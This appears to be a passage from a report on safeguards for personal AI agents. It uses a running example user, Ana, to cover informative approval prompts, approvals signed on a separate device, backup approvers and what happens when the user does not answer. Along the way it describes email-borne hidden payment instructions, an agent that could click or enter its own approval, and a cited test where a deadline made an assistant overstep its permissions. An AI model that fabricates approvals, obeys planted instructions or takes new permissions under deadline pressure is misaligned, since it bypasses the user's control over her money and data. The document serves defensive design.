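Many current approval prompts don't give people enough information to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 31 of them the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In 80 of the reports, including some of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval. The paper concludes that too many prompts with too little information push users toward allowing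 everything.

A request to Ana should tell her five things: what happened, what the agent has paused, what she can choose, when the decision is due, and what silence will mean. On the morning of the rent payment, it could read:

> An email I read last night contained hidden instructions about payments. I have paused all payments from your bank account. Your rent of €900 is due by midnight today, and you can pay it yourself in your bank's app. Do you want payments to resume, stay paused or end for good? If you don't answer, they will stay paused and the rent will not be paid.

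The message contains no sign-in link, because people would learn to trust such links and a thief could copy the format. It also has no preselected answer. For a new action, the request should also include the task the action belongs to, or a note that it belongs to none, and whether Ana can undo the action. Chen and colleagues' Alice, for example, could have recognized the prompt about the park if it had mentioned Monday's picnic.

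A plain "no" can be ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If Ana rejects a hotel, she may want a different hotel, or she may have decided to stay with a friend. Two buttons, "not this one" and "stop looking", would spare her unwanted proposals.

After a refusal, the agent shouldn't ask again unless something relevant has changed, and it should explain the change in the new request. Attackers already exploit repeated requests. In 2022 an intruder who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems kept triggering login requests on the contractor's phone until he accepted one.

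### An approval the agent cannot supply

A confirmation proves little if the agent could have produced it. Ana's agent has a browser, reads her mail and may control her computer, so it could click an "approve" button on a web page or enter a code that arrives by email. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. An agent trying to finish a booking may treat a confirmation page as another form to fill in, and the log would then contain an approval that Ana never gave.

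Vuppala proposes requiring something the agent can't provide. An ordinary sign-in may be enough for routine requests. Riskier ones need a biometric check or a passkey, which is a cryptographic key that stays on the user's device and works only after she unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint. He adds that the approval should expire and should cover only what the user saw.

For a €600 hotel deposit, this could work as follows:

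1. The agent proposes the payment to the provider's software.
2. That software, not the model, writes the request from the payment's actual details, so that a misled model can't describe a payment as a refund.
3. Ana's phone shows her the hotel, the amount and the date by which she can cancel.
4. She approves with her fingerprint, and the phone signs a message that covers exactly those details, a number that works only once and an expiry time.
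5. The software checks the signature and releases that payment and nothing else.

The agent must have no access to the phone, or at least to the part that shows the request and takes the fingerprint. OpenClaw's users have to arrange this themselves, and a dialog on the computer the agent controls is a poor substitute. Ana can still approve a payment with her fingerprint without reading the request, so this doesn't prevent approval fatigue. If she had to use her fingerprint for every calendar entry, she would soon approve requests without reading them.

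Stopping needs no such proof. Anyone holding her unlocked phone should be able to pause the agent with a single tap.

### When the user cannot be reached

If Ana doesn't answer, the agent should try the other channels she has set up and remind her once more shortly before the deadline. If she still doesn't answer, the agent should leave things as they are. Anything it has paused stays paused, and it shouldn't take a new permission because a deadline is close. Scammers can easily invent a deadline, and in Vuppala's test a real one made the assistant overstep.

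Ana can prepare for this by naming someone else. In an office, Vuppala's assistant would offer the request to a backup approver if company policy names one. Ana might name Ben, under these conditions:

- He can approve only the kinds of action she has listed, such as household bills, and only up to her own limits.
- He can pause the agent at any time.
- He can't restore access that she has withdrawn or give the agent anything new.
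- She sees everything he approved and can remove him at once.

Without such an arrangement, Ben can't approve anything on Ana's behalf. Her bank may also refuse an instruction from him unless he is an account holder or has a power of attorney. Her agent provider shouldn't decide for her either, even if its staff can see that a bill is due. The provider can review a tool or correct its own mistakes, but it can't agree to a new use of her data.

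English law sometimes lets people act without instructions in an emergency. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), nobody collected a horse that the railway had carried, so the railway put it in a stable, and the court made the owner pay the stable's charges. An agent could reasonably be given the same freedom with access it already has. If Ana's flight is canceled while she is asleep and the agent has permission to manage the booking, it can accept a free seat on the next flight. But the railway already had the horse, so the case gives little support for letting an agent take back access its user has withdrawn.

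This leaves the insurance premium that falls due after Ana has revoked the agent's access to her bank, with €3,000 at stake and no answer from her. If she named Ben as an emergency contact, the agent can tell him that the premium is due today, and he can pay it himself. If she named nobody, it goes unpaid. She could have approved an exception in advance that lets the agent pay such a bill even after a revocation, but naming a contact is safer. With the exception, the agent could still access her money after she thought she had revoked that access, and a thief would only need to invent a bill that qualified.

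### The three events side by side

The table below applies these rules to the three events. It combines the arguments so far, and no standards body, regulator or agent provider has adopted it. If two events coincide, as when Ana disconnects a tool that also turns out to be hostile, the agent takes both first acts, and access returns only when both conditions are met.

| Event | First act, without asking | Question for the user | If she doesn't answer | What restores access |
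|---|---|---|---|---|
| She withdraws a permission | Start nothing new under it and stop current work at the nearest safe point | How she wants to handle any open deadlines; the withdrawal itself needs no confirmation | The access stays withdrawn and the open jobs stay with her | A new grant that she approves |
| A tool appears hostile | Stop all calls to it and quarantine it | Whether she expected the change and, after the review, whether she wants the tool back | The tool stays off unless a reviewer finds that the alarm was false | For a false alarm, a reviewer's clearance; otherwise an explained repair, new credentials and her approval |
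| A service changes what it does with her data | Hold any transfer that the new terms would cover | Whether to allow the new use, leave the service or look for another | The hold continues, and the agent accepts nothing for her | Her agreement to the new use, or a confirmed setting that excludes her data from it |
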